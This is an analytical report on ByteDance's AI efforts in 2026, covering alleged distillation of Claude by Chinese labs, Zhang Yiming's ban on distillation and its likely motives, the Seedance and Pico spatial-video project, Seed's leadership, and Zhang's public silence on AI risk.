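Anthropic made its first accusations on 23 February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on use from China. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary of Anthropic's post, breaks down the February cases, and Hu gives the figures from the June letter and the companies' replies.

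| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleged | Reply by mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | none on Claude |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | none |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | none |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million in 44 days, through about 25,000 accounts | denied training on proprietary models' outputs |

DeepSeek had earlier answered a similar charge involving OpenAI. While the journal Nature was reviewing DeepSeek's R1 paper, the company denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's examples of reasoning, but acknowledged that its web data might contain text from GPT-4.

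On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and trade blacklists. Specialists doubted the charge because Fable 5 had been continuously available only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out, which left very little time to collect the data, train a model of that size on it and prepare the release.

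Anthropic also named another Chinese developer, Z.ai, but as of August it had not accused ByteDance. This is only weak support for ByteDance's account of itself, because Anthropic can look for suspicious use of Claude but cannot see whether a company trains on another model's answers. It might also have missed a developer that used Claude more discreetly.

### TikTok or technical independence

The Information, citing people close to the company, reported that ByteDance's difficult history with the American government over TikTok was one reason for Zhang's decision. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) instead attributes this to the two employees at the meeting. Pekingnology quotes the original sentence, so its version is safer to rely on. The attribution matters because employees at the meeting could have been reporting what Zhang said,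 and none of these accounts quotes him mentioning TikTok.

Luo's sources gave TikTok "almost zero" weight and said the long-term goal was for Seed to develop frontier intelligence by its own efforts. Liang, the chief executive, gave a similar account at a companywide meeting on 6 August. Li Yutong (2026), in *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会* ("After Zhang Yiming set the tone, ByteDance held an all-hands meeting"), quoted him as calling the theory of outside pressure a wild guess. Liang said the company wanted its teams to delay gratification and build strong technical foundations, which would matter for reaching artificial general intelligence. He knows the real reasons, but his denial is weak evidence because a Chinese chief executive would have found it hard to tell his staff that fear of Washington was shaping their research.

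Even without a threat of sanctions, ByteDance had good reason in 2023 to avoid a scandal about copying American technology. The US government had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, and in March 2023, a month before ByteDance began its GPT checks, members of Congress questioned TikTok's chief executive at a hostile public hearing. OpenAI's terms already prohibited customers from using its outputs to build competing models, so ByteDance also risked losing its account, as it later did. Defenders of ByteDance's explanation often appeal to the dates, and The Next Web argued that a policy from 2023 cannot have been an attempt to avoid sanctions that nobody threatened until 2026. That is correct, but it does not rule out these other motives, and Zhang could have had additional reasons for keeping and widening the rule in 2026.

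Hu's better argument against the TikTok explanation is that the ban covers open-weight models. Distilling K3 on ByteDance's own servers would have broken no American company's terms and involved no fake accounts, so Hu considers it free of risk to TikTok. But K3 was the model that the White House accused Moonshot of building from Claude. If Seed had trained on K3, American officials could have called the result an indirect copy of Claude. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also release open-weight models, were on Anthropic's list too. The ban's wide scope is therefore weaker evidence than Hu suggests.

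In December, Zhu publicly explained the company's technical case against distillation. He said that Seed had discussed it as the easiest way to release a strong model within months, but had decided against it for two main reasons. First, he expects future models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers that people cannot read, which would leave rivals less to copy and make distillation less useful. Second, he said that distilled data keeps a team from learning what it needs to know about its own work. If two methods of pretraining, the long initial training on general text, produce models that score 50 and 60 on a test, and training on distilled answers then lifts both to about 80, researchers can no longer tell which method was better. They also don't learn how to produce such answers themselves.

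A lab could reduce this problem by testing its models before adding distilled data. Seed did something similar in August 2025, when it released an open-weight model in versions with and without synthetic instruction data, because such data might distort later research. But keeping clean versions of everything is expensive, and it would not teach Seed's researchers how to make good data. Zhu's reasons apply equally to proprietary and open-weight teachers, so they explain the scope of the rule more naturally than TikTok does. They also fit Zhang's remark at Tsinghua in 2018 that a company's team and culture outlast its lead in technology.

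Technical independence was therefore probably the main reason for the 2026 decision, and TikTok probably made it easier. The Information reported only that TikTok was one reason, which fits most of what Luo's sources said. ByteDance had more to lose in the United States than its Chinese rivals, which would have strengthened Zhang's case for a policy he already favoured.

Employees told The Information that ByteDance's refusal to distil rivals' models was one reason its language models had fallen behind those of other Chinese labs, and Liang acknowledged in August that the gap with the leading foreign models had widened. Export controls on chips make it hard to say how much of this was due to the rule. Zhu's talk shows that the rule was still in force on 3 December 2026. He said ByteDance was not certain of reaching the front and might suffer badly if its own research fell behind.

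## The spatial-video project and Zhang's part in ByteDance's AI in 2026

ByteDance was behind in language models but strong in video, and Zhang's best-documented project of 2026 builds on that strength. In September, Bloomberg reported in *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models*, as The Star titled the article, that he was personally overseeing a model for real-time spatial video, which surrounds the viewer with a scene that the software generates as they watch. He had been coordinating business units and directing computing capacity to the work. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and ByteDance did not respond to its questions. Days later, Li Yutong reported in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型* (2026) ("OpenAI, Google and Tencent are at the gates: world models") that an insider had called some of the rumours untrue without saying which.

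### How the system is meant to work

The user would wear a headset from Pico, the virtual-reality company that ByteDance bought in 2021. When the user spoke or moved, the headset would send that information to a data centre, where a model based on Seedance would generate the next frame and stream it back. One of Bloomberg's sources said the system could deliver 20 frames per second with a delay of about 0.05 seconds.

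At 20 frames per second, a new picture arrives every 0.05 seconds. The delay is also 0.05 seconds, but it is the time the user waits for a picture that reflects what they just did. If a slow network held up every picture by half a second, 20 would still arrive each second and the motion would look just as smooth, but the room would start to turn half a second after the user did.

The two also add together. If the system checks the user's movements once per frame, it detects a movement made just after one check 0.05 seconds later, and the picture responds 0.05 seconds after that. The total delay is at most 0.10 seconds and averages 0.075. Bloomberg's source did not say whether the reported delay includes network delay, which would vary from home to home.

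Twenty frames per second is slow for a headset. The screens of Pico's newest headset refresh 90 times a second, according to iFeng Tech's *字节跳动旗下头显PICO Space Pro发布* (2026) ("ByteDance's Pico Space Pro headset launches"), so each generated picture would have to stay on screen for four or five refreshes. A headset can partly hide this by shifting the most recent picture as the head turns, but it cannot show what is behind a chair until the AI model has generated it.

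### What a world model adds

An ordinary video generator takes a prompt $c$ and produces a whole clip, frames $x_1$ to $x_T$. A world model simulates an environment and how it changes in response to actions, so it has to predict each frame from the frames so far and the user's actions $a_1$ to $a_t$:

$$\text{video generator: } p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c) \qquad \text{world model: } p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

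A world model lets a user move through a generated scene, such as a kitchen, and computes each new view in time for the next frame. If the user leaves a cup on the table, walks out and comes back, the cup should still be there. With an ordinary generated video, turning left partway through would require generating a new clip.

Good video does not guarantee any of this. Li describes Apple-π, a benchmark from a laboratory at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore that tests whether video models' output follows the laws of physics. The leading models scored only 0.473, and the researchers concluded that the models mostly match surface patterns. Google's Genie 4, released on 28 October 2026, lets users change the weather or add a character by asking, but its details still drift in long sessions, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zimubang in *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026) ("The 'world' awaits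 Zhang Yiming").

Tan Dai, the president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, has nevertheless called video generation a very effective route to world models, because a model can learn from the enormous supply of existing video without much preparation. Guo Tao, an investor whom Li interviewed, objected that ByteDance lacks data on physical interaction, such as records from robots. That gap would be serious for a model used to train robots, but less so for one used to make games and short dramas, as Bloomberg described.

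### The flywheel and its cost

According to Bloomberg's sources, Zhang sees the project as a flywheel, a business in which growth in each part drives growth in the others. Seed would supply the model and Volcano Engine the computing. Creators would design worlds with ByteDance's editing tools and reach an audience through Douyin, and Pico would sell the headsets. Moving the heavy computing to the cloud could also make the headsets cheaper.

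The weak point is the cost of serving each user. Douyin can store a video once and show it to millions of people, but an interactive world is different for everyone who enters it. One person needs 72,000 new frames an hour, and 10,000 people at once need 200,000 every second. Zimubang points out that the cost has moved from the headset to the data centre. The flywheel only works if users bring in more than their frames cost, and ByteDance has published no figures that would show whether they do.

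Zimubang also describes Zhang's 2021 resignation letter, which named virtual reality as a promising field, as advance notice of the project. It cites a Caixin report that he travelled to Weifang himself to negotiate the purchase of Pico. The letter and the reported trip are good evidence of an early interest in headsets, but the letter did not mention generated worlds, and its connection to the project is much easier to see in hindsight.

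### What ByteDance released

Bloomberg's sources expected a launch as early as October, though one warned that plans could change. ByteDance did not release the interactive model in October or November. On 11 October Tim, a presenter on a popular Chinese video channel, showed a demonstration in which a user generated a miniature room from one sentence, flew through it on a paper plane, then asked for a spoon and climbed it. ByteDance published no details, and Seed's list of releases included no world model in mid-November.

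On 2 December ByteDance released a more modest product, Seedance Space, alongside a new headset, the Pico Space Pro. Seedance Space generates video with a 180-degree field of view and a separate image for each eye. Users pick a template and describe the characters, setting and plot aloud. They can then look around inside the resulting video, but none of the launch reports describes the scene changing in response to what they do. Seedance Space is therefore not a world model, though it is based on Seedance and linked to Pico, like the model Bloomberg reported.

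Seedance Space's performance is hard to judge because ByteDance has not published a technical report, a frame rate or a maximum clip length, or said whether the generation happens in the cloud (Lignel, 2026, *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset*). At the launch, the company said that a 20-minute film made with the model costs a fifteenth as much as one made with conventional shooting and computer graphics, and takes a fifth of the time (Li, 2026, *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space*, "ByteDance releases immersive video model Seedance Space"), but it gave no breakdown of these figures.

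The headset is not cheap either. Its list price in China is 15,999 yuan (about $2,400), compared with $1,800 for Samsung's Galaxy XR and $3,700 for Apple's Vision Pro in the United States (Hayden, *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year*, 2026). The part on the head weighs only 264 grams because Pico moved the battery and main processors into a separate connected unit (TechNode, *ByteDance’s PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit*, 2026), but the buyer still has to pay for those processors.

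### Who decides what

The world-model project began well before anyone reported that Zhang was involved. In 2025 The Information reported that Zhou Chang, who had helped lead the Qwen models at Alibaba, was overseeing it at Seed. *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* (Cheng, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is an English version of reporting by the Chinese news site 36Kr, which relied mainly on unnamed people close to Seed. The four priorities were world models, keeping Seedance near the top, better coding models and making money from Doubao.

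Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, told the team to release at least one world model by the end of 2026 and to measure it against Google's Genie 3. Early in the year, ByteDance's models were about 10% behind the world's best in internal tests, and Wu repeatedly said in meetings that progress was too slow. After the Lunar New Year, Seed set up a group under Fan Haoqi, formerly of Meta, to simulate 3D worlds for games and entertainment. It also merged two groups working on models that connect vision and language to a robot's actions. Both the new group and the merged one report to Zhou.

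| Person | Position | AI decisions or work in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Rubo | Chief executive | More resources for business customers as AI agents mature | Public speech |
| Wu Yonghui | Head of Seed | Deadline and yardstick for the world model | Unnamed sources |
| Zhou Chang | World models at Seed | Management of the robotics and entertainment groups | Unnamed sources |
| Zhu Wenjia | Post-training at Seed | Technical case against distillation | Public talk |
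| Zhang Yiming | Controlling shareholder, no executive post | Refusal to distil open-weight models; coordination and computing for spatial video | Unnamed sources |

Wu and Zhou could run the research, but neither had authority over Pico, the cloud business and Douyin. Getting those units to work together is normally a chief executive's job, and Bloomberg reported that Zhang was doing it. If the report is right, he was directing part of the company in 2026, which goes well beyond advising it. He may have given the project more resources and higher priority, but there is no evidence that he started it or set its deadline.

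Other changes at Seed have no reported link to Zhang. In September, TechNode described a reorganisation that created four departments: one for pretraining data, one called Horizon RL, and two for the final training of models for work and for chat. It did not attribute the plan to anyone. ByteDance also began requiring several of its application teams to use Seed's models. 36Kr's source, a Seed employee, did not attribute this requirement to Zhang.

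The investor Xu Xin said on a podcast that Zhang spends half of his working time on Seed. Xu does not work at ByteDance, so the claim is second-hand, and half the working time of someone without an executive job could be ten hours a week or forty. The claim is plausible as a rough description because it fits both the Bloomberg report and the accounts of Zhang at Seed's technical reviews, but it is not evidence of how many decisions he makes there.

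### The results so far

Seed's language models were still behind. Bloomberg described ByteDance in September as trying to catch up with Alibaba and Moonshot. In November, TMTPost reported that Zhang thought the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up with the frontier before 2029 or 2030. TMTPost's account is also second-hand, but a founder has little reason to make his company sound further behind than he thinks it is.

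According to Cheng, ByteDance's business teams had earlier been reluctant to use Seed's coding model because of its limitations, and the company's coding tool, Trae, at first also used DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. Seed therefore got little feedback from real use, which made the model harder to improve. Requiring teams to use Seed's models should increase that feedback, although the teams may have to work with worse tools in the meantime.

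Seedance has done much better. Bloomberg called it ByteDance's signature AI success and said that independent film studios and start-ups had made it their usual choice. Seedance 2.5, released at the end of July, doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 reference items at once. These reports are evidence of adoption and features but don't independently rank its quality. Two people who work on its data told 36Kr that Seedance had reached a ceiling in pretraining and needed cleaner data. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) indicates that a successor was close.

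Doubao passed 200 million daily users after the Lunar New Year, according to several of 36Kr's sources, and Bloomberg still called it China's most popular AI chatbot in September. ByteDance introduced paid plans partly to cover the high cost of serving so many users. Its overseas counterpart to Doubao, Dola, had just over ten million daily users at the end of 2025 and a target of 30 million for the end of 2026.

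ByteDance had secured a $30 billion loan by early September and was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion on AI, according to TNW's *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (2026). The upper figure is more than one and a half times its 2025 net profit of $42 billion. The budget for world-model training data was the largest for any of its models, but it was an eight-figure sum in yuan, or at most about $15 million. Nearly all the money must therefore go elsewhere, presumably mostly into chips and data centres.

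Some analysts give Zhang much of the credit. When he became Asia's richest person in September, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said "He plays his cards right" (Zhang Weilan, *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest reflects China’s AI monetization*, Global Times, 2026). Zhang Yiming controls the company and could have stopped the investment, so he deserves some credit for its scale. But Seedance 2.0 owed its quality to a large pool of training data and more than 2,000 reviewers, according to 36Kr, and Seedance 2.5 came out before Bloomberg reported his work on spatial video. Doubao also benefited from its parent company's hundreds of millions of users and large profits from older apps. Zhang built much of that business, but thousands of other people have run it since 2021.

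### Zhang on the risks of AI

Zhang has made no known statement on AI safety, AI regulation or the dangers of general AI. His reported remarks to Seed in 2026 were about how ByteDance should catch up, and his Zhichun speech was about education. The closest he has come was at Tsinghua in 2018, when he discussed narrow recommendations and the duties of large platforms, but that concerned a different technology. His silence is weak evidence of indifference, because he rarely speaks in public and could have discussed these risks inside ByteDance without a leak. He has influence over one of China's largest AI programmes, yet outsiders do not know what danger, if any, would persuade him to slow it down.
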